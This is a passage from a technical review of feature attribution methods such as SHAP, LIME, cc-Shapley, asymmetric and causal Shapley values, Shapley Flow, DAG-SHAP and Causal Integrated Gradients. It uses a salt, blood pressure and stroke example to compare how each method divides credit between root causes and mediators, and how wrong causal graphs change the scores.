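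It does favour them when the mediator is itself a collider. Suppose an inherited tendency, $H$, accounts for all the variation in blood pressure that salt does not, and also raises the risk of stroke in other ways:

$$M = R + H, \qquad Y = M + 0.5R + 0.5H + U_Y$$

The hospital has not recorded $H$, but it equals $M - R$. Substituting this gives a predictor of $1.5M$, so marginal SHAP and LIME give salt a score of zero, even though cutting salt by one unit would lower $Y$ by 1.5. Among patients with the same blood pressure, those who eat less salt must have a worse inherited tendency, and the harm from that tendency cancels the benefit of eating less salt. If the coefficient on $H$ were 1 instead of 0.5, the predictor would be $2M - 0.5R$, and salt would appear protective.

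A tester could easily mistake this for the ordinary effect of a mediator. In the earlier examples without hidden causes, the ideal predictor gave salt a weight equal to its direct effect. Here the weight is lower than the direct effect because the mediator and the outcome share a hidden cause.

### Intervening on the context

Martin and Haufe's remedy is called cc-Shapley, short for "causal context Shapley". When it measures what one feature adds to a set $S$ of others, it treats the others as set from outside, not merely observed:

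$$I_{do(S)}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$$

The method then averages these differences over all possible sets, using the usual Shapley weights. It still only observes the feature being scored. If it intervened on that feature too, glucose would get no credit, because in this graph changing a patient's glucose does not change whether the patient has diabetes.

cc-Shapley scores carbohydrates in the context of glucose by setting glucose to a fixed value. This deletes the arrows from carbohydrates and diabetes into glucose, so knowing the carbohydrates no longer changes the probability of diabetes. Both terms for carbohydrates are then zero. The method scores glucose in the context of carbohydrates by setting carbohydrates. Nothing in the graph causes carbohydrates, so setting them has the same result as observing them. Accounting for carbohydrates therefore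 still removes noise from glucose, and glucose keeps the resulting credit. For the patient above, ordinary Shapley values are −0.17 for carbohydrates and 0.05 for glucose, while cc-Shapley gives 0 and 0.05. The cc-Shapley scores no longer add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, so the method does not satisfy completeness.

In a second simulation, the root cause is body mass index, which raises the risk of diabetes. Both raise two measures of blood sugar. Ordinary Shapley values are negative for a high body mass index, as if it were evidence against diabetes, because it offers another explanation for high blood sugar. This collider bias reverses the sign of the root cause's score, while the blood sugar measures, which are effects of diabetes, keep their credit. With cc-Shapley, the score for body mass index becomes positive.

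Martin and Haufe also generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each and measured how one feature's coefficient changed when they added another feature as context. When the added feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it often moved the coefficient far from its value without context, while intervening on it left the coefficient almost unchanged. They inferred the causal graphs from the data, which the linear equations and non-normal noise made easier. In a real dataset of protein concentrations, cc-Shapley values stayed closer to the single-feature scores than ordinary Shapley values did, but this is weaker evidence because the dataset has no known correct scores.

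The method needs a causal graph and assumes that the graph omits no common causes. It is also slow, because with eight features, each feature has 128 possible contexts, and each context requires two fitted models.

Nor does cc-Shapley remove ordinary confounding. Because it only observes the feature it scores, thirst still gets credit for its association with salt.

### Scoring one feature at a time

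A simpler way to avoid collider bias is to ignore the other features altogether. Single-feature importance is the change in the expected outcome when only one feature is known:

$$I_{\varnothing}(X_j) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j] - \mathbb{E}[Y]$$

Breakfast gets exactly zero, and this doesn't require a causal graph. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* uses this idea in PatternGAM, a method for models that add up a separate curve for each feature. Wilming and colleagues likewise found that measures based on how each feature varies with the model's output gave zero to their suppressor.

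The table compares the measures for the patient with $R = M = T = 1$ and all three features recorded.

| Measure | Salt (R) | Blood pressure (M) | Thirst (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| cc-Shapley | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| Single-feature importance | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

Single-feature importance gives salt its total effect, but confounding by salt makes it exaggerate the effect of blood pressure and give thirst half as much credit as salt. An analyst looking for neglected root causes might therefore start with this method, but would need another way to separate the causes from features like thirst.

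The main drawback of single-feature importance is that it misses features that matter only in combination. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give the example $Y = ZW + \varepsilon$, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent standard normal variables and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Knowing $Z$ alone doesn't change the expected value of $Y$, because $W$ averages zero. The same is true of $W$, so both features get zero importance, although together they determine all of $Y$ except the noise.

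Their example also includes a proxy, $Q$, which has correlation $\rho$ with $Z$ and does not appear in the equation. With $\rho = 0.9$, the importance measures differ on all three features.

| Measure | Z | W | Q (proxy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature importance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain from adding the feature last | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Shapley importance | 0.23 | 0.635 | 0.135 |

$Q$ gets Shapley credit because it improves the prediction when $W$ is known and $Z$ is not. Martin and Haufe use the product of two fair coin flips to make the same argument against single-feature importance. Their example works if the flips are coded as −1 and 1, but not with the 0 and 1 they use, because each flip alone then gives some information about the product.

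*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) proposes a partial remedy called PatternLocal. It fits a local linear model, as LIME does, then scores each feature by how it varies with that model's output across nearby real cases. In the paper's test, the outcome depends on whether two hidden signals have the same sign. The first two features are these signals, each mixed with the same noise, and the third is the noise itself. LIME and KernelSHAP (SHAP computed by a LIME-style regression) gave the noise substantial credit, while PatternLocal reduced its score almost to zero and still credited the two informative features.

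PatternLocal also did better than the other explainers on most of the image tests, although simple edge filters matched or beat it when shapes moved against correlated noise. It needs enough representative data near each case, and it does not solve confounding. In the running example, salt and thirst would get equal scores with a wide neighbourhood because they vary equally with the model's output.

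### Salience in images

All these problems concern the relations between features and the outcome. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested whether those relations mainly drive attributions in image models or whether explainers highlight whatever stands out.

The researchers made three training sets from 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark helped to predict the animal. In the balanced set, half of each had it, and in the last set none did. The researchers trained convolutional neural networks, a standard type of image model, on each set, with five random splits of the data and five random starts per split. They then used five methods to explain the predictions for the same test images with and without the watermark: Deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP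 and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation.

The networks trained on confounded data relied on the watermark. Their AUROC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect ranking) was 0.92 on confounded test images but 0.79 on balanced ones. Networks trained on balanced data scored about 0.89 on both.

The explanations barely reflected this difference. Pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent, whichever set the network had trained on. The presence of the watermark explained 45–67% of the variation in this relative importance, depending on the explainer, while whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced data explained only 2–3%. For Gradient SHAP, the figures were 63% and 2%. The explainers gave the watermark more importance in networks trained without watermarks than in the others.

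Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that dark pixels, rather than bright ones, had high values. The networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. A second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, changed the brightness of whole images. Four of the five explainers gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter images and less in darker ones, regardless of how the networks had been trained.

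Part of the result for Gradient SHAP may come from its baseline, an image of zeros. In a linear model, SHAP with a single baseline multiplies each weight by the pixel's difference from that baseline, so pixels with high values tend to get large scores. If the encoding is reversed, the pixels that had low values tend to get the large scores instead. Marginal SHAP on a table of patients uses the population as its baseline, so the nearest equivalent to a high-valued pixel is an unusually high or low value.

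The study did not test LIME, tabular data or other types of network, and it did not control the information in the animals themselves, so it does not estimate how strongly salience affects a hospital's SHAP chart. Salience also does not consistently favor root causes or mediators. An extreme salt reading can move a root cause up the ranking for one patient, and an extreme blood pressure reading can move a mediator up for another.

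## Attribution methods that use a causal graph

SHAP and LIME use a model and its inputs, which don't show whether one feature causes another. Several newer methods add a causal graph. All of them can move credit from blood pressure to salt, but they differ in how much they move.

### Why total effects add up to too much

As the first section showed, the total effects for the patient with $R = M = 1$ add up to 2.5, while the prediction is only 1.5 above average. The excess has the same source whatever the coefficients are. If $M = aR + U_M$ and the model is $f = bM + cR$, a patient with the values $r$ and $m$ has

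$$\underbrace{(c + ab)\,r + b\,m}_{\text{total effects}} \;-\; \underbrace{(b\,m + c\,r)}_{\text{prediction gap}} \;=\; ab\,r$$

The difference, $ab\,r$, is the indirect effect of $R$, which is counted twice. This overlap grows with the length of the chain. If ten features form a chain in which each copies the one before it, and the model uses only the last, each feature's total effect equals the whole gap, so the total effects sum to ten times the gap.

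A complete attribution therefore has to take the overlap away from some feature. Marginal SHAP takes it from the root cause, which leaves 0.5 for $R$ and 1.0 for $M$. Other methods take it from the mediator, split it, or drop the requirement that the features' scores add up to the gap.

### Revealing causes before their effects

Ordinary SHAP averages over every order in which the features can be revealed. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, replace this with a weighted average:

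$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{features up to and including } i) - v(\text{features before } i)\bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is an order and the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. To favour root causes, Frye and colleagues give equal weight to every order in which causes come before their effects, and no weight to the others. They define $v$ as conditional SHAP does. In the running example only one order survives, $R$ and then $M$, so

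$$\phi_R = v(\{R\}) - v(\varnothing) = 1.5, \qquad \phi_M = v(\{R,M\}) - v(\{R\}) = 1.5 - 1.5 = 0$$

$R$ gets its total effect. $M$ gets nothing because this patient's blood pressure is exactly what the salt intake predicts. For other patients, $R$ gets $1.5R$ and $M$ gets $M - R$, so the mediator gets credit only for its own noise.

Asymmetric Shapley values give up symmetry, the rule that two features must get equal scores if they add the same amount to every set of other features. Frye and colleagues consider this rule wrong for causal chains. If salt completely determined blood pressure, the two would be interchangeable as predictors, and symmetry would require them to share credit equally even though one causes the other.

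The method can use incomplete causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict who earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before eight other features, such as marital status and education, and did not specify an order within either group. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. They explain this difference by the information sex provides about later features, including marital status, occupation and working hours. Because $v$ is conditional, the score would include any such association, whether or not sex causes it.

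Reversing the order answers a different question, such as whether gender affects college admission beyond its influence on which department people apply to. Frye and colleagues address this question by revealing the department first. In the running example, revealing $M$ first gives 1.25 to $M$ and 0.25 to $R$. $R$ receives only half of its direct effect because the value of $M$ already partly predicts $R$.

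Wang and colleagues object that asymmetric values hide downstream causes. A doctor who saw a score of zero for blood pressure ($M$) might conclude that a drug to lower it would be useless, even though lowering $M$ by one unit lowers $Y$ by 1.0.

Heskes and colleagues found that adding an arrow with zero effect to the causal graph can also change the scores. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two independent coin flips differ and 0 when they match. When the output is 1, it is 0.5 above average, and each flip gets 0.25. If the analyst then adds an arrow from the first flip to the second, with an effect of zero, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first flip and 0.5 for the second. This happens because knowing only the first flip doesn't change the expected output.

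### Interactions can favour the later variable

The coin flips are an instance of a more general problem. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, studied it by measuring how much of the outcome's variance each feature accounts for, since local scores in a regression average out to zero. In one of their examples, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent standard normal variables and

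$$T = (2X_1 + 2X_2)^2 = 4X_1^2 + 4X_2^2 + 8X_1X_2$$

The three terms on the right have variances of 32, 32 and 64. If $X_1$ comes first, it explains only its own 32, because the expected value of the product is zero while $X_2$ is unknown. $X_2$ then gets its own 32 and all 64 from the product, so it gets three times the credit of $X_1$, although the formula is symmetric in the two. If $T$ is just $X_1X_2$, the later variable gets all the credit.

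These two variables don't affect each other, but Kelen and colleagues also give a version in which the first causes the second. Let $X_2 = X_1 + 2Z$, where $Z$ is independent standard normal noise, and let $T = (X_1 + X_2)^2$. Substituting for $X_2$ gives $T = (2X_1 + 2Z)^2$, so the root cause again gets 25% of the credit and the mediator 75%. Ordinary Shapley values, applied to the same variances, would give the root 22%, so revealing the root first, which is supposed to favour it, adds only about three percentage points here.

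When features are revealed one at a time, the earlier of two features gets credit for information they both carry, while the later gets credit for information that only their combination provides. Real data can contain both. In a dataset of American communities, the share of people aged 12 to 29 explains 7.58% of the variance in violent crime, and the share of men who have never married explains 9.22%. Together they explain 22.70%, more than the sum of 16.80%, even though their strong correlation (0.79) suggests that they repeat much of the same information. Whichever is revealed second therefore gets credit for well over what it explains alone.

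Kelen and colleagues conclude that asymmetric values are not always reliable for root-cause analysis and propose using them with additive models, which are sums of separate functions of each feature. Such a model cannot represent the product in the example, so each variable gets 32, but half of the variance remains unexplained. Using an additive model raises the unexplained share only slightly on the crime data, from 38% to 41%, but raises it from 63% to 83% on air pollution data from five Chinese cities.

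Additive models don't remove the problem completely. Kelen and colleagues prove that the later feature gains nothing from its position if the two parts of the model are positively correlated, but this guarantee fails when they are negatively correlated. For example, let $A$ and $B$ be independent standard normal variables, with $X_1 = 0.1A + B$, $X_2 = 0.1A - B$ and $T = A$. Each feature alone explains about 1% of the variance, but together they explain all of it because $T = 5X_1 + 5X_2$, so the later feature gets the remaining 99%. Each feature acts as a suppressor, cancelling the noise $B$ in the other. Kelen and colleagues found no such case in their real datasets.

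They also applied the method to mobile network data, with ten groups of features and a causal graph drawn up with experts. The graph allowed 1,134 orderings of the groups, but these contained only 62 distinct sets of groups, so 62 models were enough to compute every score. Additive and unrestricted models gave broadly similar results, which suggests that harmful interactions were limited in this data.

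### Causal Shapley values split the overlap

Heskes and colleagues keep all the orders and change the way absent features behave:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

Features outside $S$ respond to the ones inside it as they would to an intervention. Setting salt to 1 raises the expected blood pressure to 1, so $v(\{R\}) = 1.5$, as in conditional SHAP. Setting blood pressure to 1 does not affect salt, so $v(\{M\})$ is 1.0 instead of 1.25. The scores are

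$$\phi_R = \tfrac12(1.5 - 0) + \tfrac12(1.5 - 1.0) = 1.0, \qquad \phi_M = \tfrac12(1.0 - 0) + \tfrac12(1.5 - 1.5) = 0.5$$

$R$ gets its direct effect of 0.5 plus half of its indirect effect of 1.0. The method removes the credit that $M$ got only for being a clue to $R$ under conditional SHAP, which gives 0.875 to $R$ and 0.625 to $M$.

Each score also divides into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in expected output when the feature's actual value enters the model and the other absent features keep their previous distribution. The indirect part is the further change when that distribution shifts in response to the feature's value. For $R$, each part is 0.5. For $M$, the indirect part is zero because no feature is downstream of it.

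Heskes and colleagues defend causal Shapley values with a theory that people explain events by comparing what happened with what would have been normal. For example, 13°C is warm for winter but cool for autumn. Marginal SHAP explains predicted bike rentals on two such days in the same way, while causal Shapley values account for the season.

Instead of a full graph, the user supplies groups of features ordered from earlier to later, and states whether the features within each group are correlated because of a hidden common cause or because they affect one another. Setting one feature changes the others in its group only if they affect one another. Heskes and colleagues use the example of obesity and sleep apnoea, which could be linked by a shared genetic tendency or could each worsen the other. Asymmetric values based on conditional expectations cannot distinguish these cases and give obesity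 credit in both.

Like conditional SHAP, splitting the overlap takes credit from salt whenever the hospital records another step between salt and blood pressure. This is Wang and colleagues' main objection. The mediator also gets credit for a change that began elsewhere. The patient with $R = M = 1$ has no unusual noise in $M$, and the whole departure from average began with $R$, yet $M$ gets a third of the credit. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, consider this a mistake because it mixes $M$'s own contribution with what it inherits.

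### Crediting arrows instead of features

Wang and colleagues avoid the choice between root and mediator by giving credit to the arrows of the graph, which they call edges. Their method, Shapley Flow, explains the difference between a patient and a background case, for example a patient with average values. Each edge carries a value from one variable to the next, and the algorithm switches the edges from background to actual values one at a time:

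1. Set every variable to its background value, and choose an order for the edges that leave each variable.
2. From the source, send the new value along the first edge. Recompute the variable at the other end, using old values for any edges not yet switched.
3. Continue from that variable in the same way until the change reaches the model's output. Credit the change in output to every edge on the path just followed.
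4. Return to the last variable that still has an unused edge, and repeat until no edges remain.
5. Average the credits over all possible orders, or over a random sample of them.

In the running example, let the background patient have $R = M = 0$, so the output starts at 0. The algorithm first sends the new salt value along $R \to M$, which raises $M$ to 1, and then sends the new value of $M$ to the output, which rises to 1.0. Both edges get 1.0. The algorithm then sends the salt value along the direct edge from $R$ to the output, which rises to 1.5, so that edge gets 0.5. Updating the direct edge first gives the same credits because the model is linear.

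The overlap of 1.0 now appears on two successive edges without being counted twice. Wang and colleagues require the credits to add up to the gap across every cut that separates the sources from the output, not across all features. A cut next to the output crosses $M \to$ output and $R \to$ output, with credits of 1.0 and 0.5. A cut just after $R$ crosses $R \to M$ and $R \to$ output, with the same credits, so both cuts total 1.5. The credits on the edges leaving each variable add up to its total effect, which is 1.5 for $R$ and 1.0 for $M$.

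The edge from $R$ to the output belongs to both cuts, and the axiom of boundary consistency requires such an edge to get the same credit from either one. To satisfy this axiom, the algorithm follows each change all the way to the output before starting on the next edge. The credit upstream then doesn't depend on how much detail the graph contains further down. If the hospital adds two steps between salt and blood pressure, each new edge gets a credit of 1.0, and salt's credit stays at 1.5. Wang and colleagues prove that Shapley Flow is the only method that satisfies boundary consistency together with completeness on each cut, linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their scores) and zero credit for edges that never change the output.

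The user has to supply a complete causal graph and an equation for every variable. Wang and colleagues fitted boosted trees to predict each feature from its causes, then added a noise variable to each feature for the part the trees could not predict. If a patient has $R = 0$ and $M = 3$, a credit of 3 flows from $M$'s noise variable through $M$ to the output.

Sun and colleagues correctly object that the features' scores no longer add up to the prediction gap. This follows from the design. Shapley Flow includes a mediator's own influence through the noise variables, although Sun and colleagues also claim that the method leaves it out.

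*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) introduced the recursive Shapley value, which also traces how changes at the sources spread through a graph. It credits the sources first and then passes the credit along their outgoing edges. In a linear model, the flow through an edge does not depend on the order of the changes, so the running example would get the same edge credits as with Shapley Flow. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) compares the recursive Shapley value with direct, indirect and path-specific effects and argues that those effects do not adequately describe how a change spreads.

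Sun and colleagues' own method, DAG-SHAP, also works on edges but makes the features' scores add up to the gap. It fixes the values on individual edges, in any order that puts the edges into a variable before the edges out of it. A feature's score is the sum of what its outgoing edges add. In the running example, fixing $R \to M$ adds 1.0 and fixing $R \to$ output adds 0.5, so $R$ gets 1.5. Fixing $M \to$ output adds nothing because $M$ is already expected to be 1, so $M$ gets 0.

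In linear models like this one, DAG-SHAP matches asymmetric Shapley values. The two differ when features interact, because in DAG-SHAP the root's direct edge may come after the mediator's and so receive part of the joint effect. For example, if the model is $f = RM$ and the patient has $R = 1$ and $M = 2$, the prediction is 2 and the average is 1. Asymmetric Shapley values give the root 0 and the mediator 1, while DAG-SHAP gives them one third and two thirds. DAG-SHAP therefore reduces the problem that Kelen and colleagues found, but it still gives the mediator a score of 0 in the linear example, so Wang and colleagues' warning about useful drugs also applies to it.

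### Explaining the outcome, and learning the graph

The methods so far explain the output of a model, which may have ignored a real cause. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, propose do-Shapley values, which can explain the outcome itself:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

With the ideal predictor, do-Shapley values and causal Shapley values both give 1.0 to $R$ and 0.5 to $M$. They differ if an L1 penalty has removed salt and left $f = M$. Causal Shapley values then give 0.5 to each feature, so salt gets credit for half of its indirect effect and none of its direct effect. Do-Shapley values remain at 1.0 and 0.5 because they do not depend on the model.

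For an auditor, that independence is a defect because a flaw in the model would not show up in the scores. Estimation is also harder, since each subset of features requires evaluating a different intervention, and the data may not determine all the effects when there are hidden common causes. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) addresses the computation by fitting one causal model for all the interventions, so the analyst doesn't have to derive a separate formula for each subset.

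*Causal SHAP* is for users who have no graph. It infers one with the PC algorithm, which starts by linking every pair of variables and removes a link if the two are independent given some set of others. PC then looks for colliders to determine the direction of some of the remaining links. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each link. Causal SHAP multiplies causal Shapley values by each feature's share of the total causal strength, then rescales the results so they add up to the prediction gap.

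Given the true graph of the running example, the total effects of 1.5 and 1.0 become shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying these by the causal Shapley values of 1.0 and 0.5 gives 0.6 and 0.2, and rescaling gives

$$\phi_R = 0.6 \times \frac{1.5}{0.8} = 1.125, \qquad \phi_M = 0.2 \times \frac{1.5}{0.8} = 0.375$$

The calculation uses causal effects twice, in $v$ and in the shares, and no general principle determines the resulting three-to-one ratio. The rescaling can also fail. For a patient with $R = 1$ and $M = -1$, the weighted scores are 0.6 and −0.6, so the last step divides by zero. For a patient with $R = 1$ and $M = -0.9$, the final scores are −6.0 for salt and 5.6 for blood pressure, although the prediction is only 0.4 below average and the salt intake is high.

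More basically, PC could not discover the graph in this example. $R$, $M$ and $Y$ all remain dependent given any of the others, so PC removes no links and finds no colliders. In a pure chain, it would remove the link between $R$ and $Y$, but it could not determine whether $R$ causes $M$ or $M$ causes $R$, even if an analyst specified that $Y$ comes last. An analyst needs that direction to tell a root cause from a mediator. The simulated datasets in *Causal SHAP* are easier for PC. In one, smoking and stress independently affect coffee drinking, so PC has a collider to find. The method also assumes that no hidden variable affects the measured ones.

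### A case for ranking the nearer cause higher

All these methods treat the mediator's lead in marginal SHAP as something to correct. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* takes the opposite side, although it treats that choice as a convention. Its score, probabilistic causal impact, does not divide a prediction gap at all. For a numerical outcome, it compares two simulated worlds:

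$$\text{impact} = \mathbb{E}\,|Y^{n} - y^{*}| - \mathbb{E}\,|Y^{s} - y^{*}|$$

Here $y^*$ is the outcome that occurred. $Y^n$ is the outcome when the candidate cause takes a random alternative value, which tests whether the actual value was necessary. $Y^s$ is the outcome when the candidate keeps its actual value while the noise varies, which tests whether that value was sufficient. The full method averages over sets of candidates and may also hold other variables, called witnesses, at their actual values when computing both $Y^n$ and $Y^s$.

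In the paper's chain, $X \to M \to Y$, with all three variables equal to 1, $M$ scores 0.283 and $X$ scores 0.249. Giving either variable a random value moves $Y$ equally far from 1 on average. $M$, the nearer cause, scores higher because only the noise in $Y$ can change the outcome when $M$ keeps its value, whereas the noise in $M$ can also change it when $X$ keeps its value. This agrees with Lu and colleagues' result that, in a pure chain of binary variables, the mediator's effect is at least as large as the root's.

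The margin is small, and according to the paper, other noise levels could reverse it. The gap widens when the third variable can act as a witness, with values of 0.319 for $M$ and 0.186 for $X$, because holding $M$ fixed blocks the only route by which $X$ affects $Y$.

In the running example, where salt also acts directly, the scores depend heavily on the witnesses. Suppose $U_Y$ has variance 1 and the outcome is $y^* = 1.5$. Applying the formula to one feature at a time gives 0.93 for both $R$ and $M$. If the other feature is held at its actual value, $R$ drops to 0.18 and $M$ to 0.81. The features therefore tie when blood pressure can respond to salt, but the mediator has a large lead when blood pressure is held fixed. This resembles the difference between total and direct effects.

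The paper uses witnesses because a route may have been inactive in a particular case. In the bank example, Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejected her without checking it. SHAP gives 0.174 to her credit and 0.107 to her gender. With witnesses, probabilistic causal impact gives 0.199 to credit and 0.263 to gender. That order is more sensible, though 0.199 is still high for something the bank never checked.

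Human judgement doesn't clearly favour one end of the chain either. Heskes and colleagues cite one theory in which people judge causes by averaging over possible scenarios, which resembles the even split of causal Shapley values. They cite another in which people mainly blame the root cause when events happen in a series over time.

To use probabilistic causal impact, the user must supply a full causal model and decide how much weight to give each set of candidates and witnesses, which is more than most of the alternatives require.

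### What happens when the graph is wrong

The next table gives the scores of $R$ and $M$ for the same patient and predictor, $f = M + 0.5R$, under three graphs. The first graph is correct, the second reverses the arrow between salt and blood pressure, and the third omits that arrow. For Shapley Flow, each feature's score is the sum over its outgoing edges.

| Method | What the user supplies | R → M (correct): R, M | M → R: R, M | No arrow: R, M |
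|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Shapley | A partial order | 1.50, 0 | 0.25, 1.25 | 0.88, 0.63 |
| Causal Shapley | A partial order and the reason for other correlations | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.38, 1.13 | 0.50, 1.00 |
| Shapley Flow | A full graph and an equation for each feature | 1.50, 1.00 | 0.50, 1.25 | 0.50, 1.00 |
| DAG-SHAP | A full graph and a way to simulate each feature | 1.50, 0 | 0.25, 1.25 | 0.50, 1.00 |
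| Causal SHAP | Data from which to infer a graph | 1.13, 0.38 | 0.18, 1.32 | 0.30, 1.20 |

Reversing one arrow reverses the ranking in every row. Without the arrow, three of the methods give the same scores as marginal SHAP, and asymmetric Shapley values match conditional SHAP.

The last column applies if salt does not affect blood pressure and a hidden common cause, such as a taste for rich food, links the two. The total effect of salt is then 0.5. Causal Shapley values, Shapley Flow and DAG-SHAP would correctly give salt this value, but asymmetric values would still give it 0.88, because high salt intake would still predict higher blood pressure. An analyst who mistook this correlation for an effect of salt would use the first column and overstate the benefit of eating less salt by up to a factor of three.

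A better fit to the data may not expose such errors. If the noise is normal, the equations $M = R + U_M$ and $R = 0.5M + U'$, with suitable variances, produce the same joint distribution of salt and blood pressure, so no amount of data on these two features could show which graph is right. Determining the direction then requires other evidence, such as an experiment or knowledge of which event came first.

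For most real datasets, people have only a rough idea of the graph. Wang and colleagues drew one for 18 health measurements from a national survey, with age, race and sex as sources, and described it as an oversimplification for illustration. Asymmetric and causal Shapley values have an advantage here because the user can leave uncertain relations unordered. But the order of a suspected root cause and its mediator affects the division of credit most. An analyst who is unsure of that order can at least compute the scores under each plausible graph and check whether the ranking changes.

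## Experiments on where the credit lands

Examples with two or three features show how SHAP and its variants divide credit, but not how much the division matters in larger systems or in models trained on real data. Several teams have measured this, but most were also introducing their own methods, so they chose the standard for judging the older ones.

### Errors against direct and total effects

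Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow and three other methods on linear models. Their synthetic system was a random 10-node graph in which each possible arrow existed with probability 0.5. Their real data covered 9,932 people from the national health survey, and they used the causal graph they had drawn for it. For 1,000 test cases from each source, they compared the features' scores with two kinds of true effect.

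The direct effect was the model's coefficient times the difference between a feature's actual value and its value in a background case. They used "indirect effect" for the whole change in the output when an intervention moved the feature from its background value to its actual one, which Pearl calls the total effect. The table gives the mean absolute errors.

| Method | Direct, health data | Direct, synthetic | Total, health data | Total, synthetic |
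|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Marginal SHAP and Shapley Flow would produce these zeros on any linear dataset, because the zeros follow from how the methods are defined. With a single background case $x'$, a feature's marginal SHAP score in a linear model is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which is how Wang and colleagues define the direct effect. In Shapley Flow, the credits on a feature's outgoing edges add up to its total effect, and the edge into the model carries the direct effect.

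For the same reason, marginal SHAP's error against the total effect is the part of the effect that passes through other features, so the errors of 0.8 and 1.1 measure the size of the indirect effects in these two graphs. The health figure also depends on equations fitted to a graph that Wang and colleagues call an oversimplification, so a better graph would change it. The health errors had a standard deviation of 2.7, more than three times their mean, which suggests that a few large errors account for much of the average.

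Completeness also causes part of the error, because it forces attributions to add up to the prediction gap, and total effects usually do not. For the patient with $R = M = 1$, asymmetric Shapley values only move marginal SHAP's error of 1.0 from $R$ to $M$. This may be why revealing causes first did not reduce the average error on the synthetic graphs. Conditional SHAP matched total effects less closely than marginal SHAP did in both datasets, so switching to it does not fix the missing indirect effects.

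Wang and colleagues also trained boosted trees on the health data and explained the prediction for a 40-year-old, using a 35-year-old as the background case. Marginal SHAP gave age, a root cause in their graph, a value of 0.10. Asymmetric Shapley values, which include age's effect through blood pressure, gave it 0.16. Conditional SHAP gave it −0.26, as if being older protected this person from death, although older people in the data died sooner.

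The negative score arises when the method reveals the person's serum magnesium before their age. People with this magnesium level are on average older than 40, so revealing the true age lowers the predicted risk. The score of −0.26 was the largest conditional score of any feature in absolute size, so a root cause can top a chart of absolute values even when its score has the wrong sign.

### A benchmark with up to 1,000 features

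*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Its method, CIG, extends integrated gradients, an older technique that moves all the inputs in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values and credits each feature with the change in output due to its own movement. CIG also uses a causal graph and a fitted prediction of each feature from its direct causes. The causes get credit for the part of the feature's movement that they predict, and the feature keeps credit for the rest. In the running example with a baseline of zero, $R$ gets $1.5R$ and $M$ gets $M - R$, as with asymmetric Shapley values. The scores add up to the prediction gap, and the calculation is far faster than for causal Shapley values. The current version follows effects through at most two steps, so if a model uses only the last feature in a chain, a root three steps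 earlier gets no credit.

The benchmark used random causal graphs with 100 to 1,000 features and a maximum depth of two. Each downstream feature depended on its causes through a linear equation, an S-shaped curve or an interaction. The target was a weighted sum of a random 20% of the features plus noise, and the model was a linear regression with an L1 penalty.

Michiels and colleagues compared each method's scores with conditional average treatment effects. A feature's effect is the change in the model's expected output when an intervention moves the feature from its baseline to its actual value, while the other root causes keep their actual values. They measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and near 0 if they are unrelated.

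CIG's ranking of the root causes matched their true effects almost perfectly. Causal Shapley values did nearly as well, while conditional SHAP and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. CIG also did best when the ranking included every feature.

Marginal SHAP was not in the comparison, but in a linear model it gives the same scores as integrated gradients if both use a baseline of zeros. Four fifths of the features were absent from the target's equation, so a well-trained model would ignore most of them. Both methods give a score of zero to any feature the model ignores, even a root cause with large effects through other features. The low correlation for roots therefore also follows from how the methods are defined.

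CIG is also almost guaranteed to succeed with root causes, because in a linear system its score for a root and the treatment effect both equal the root's total effect times the root's distance from the baseline. Mediators are a harder test, as a patient with $R = 1$ and $M = 2$ in the running example illustrates.

| Measure | R | M |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment effect | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| CIG | 1.5 | 1.0 |
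| Causal Shapley | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 2.0 |

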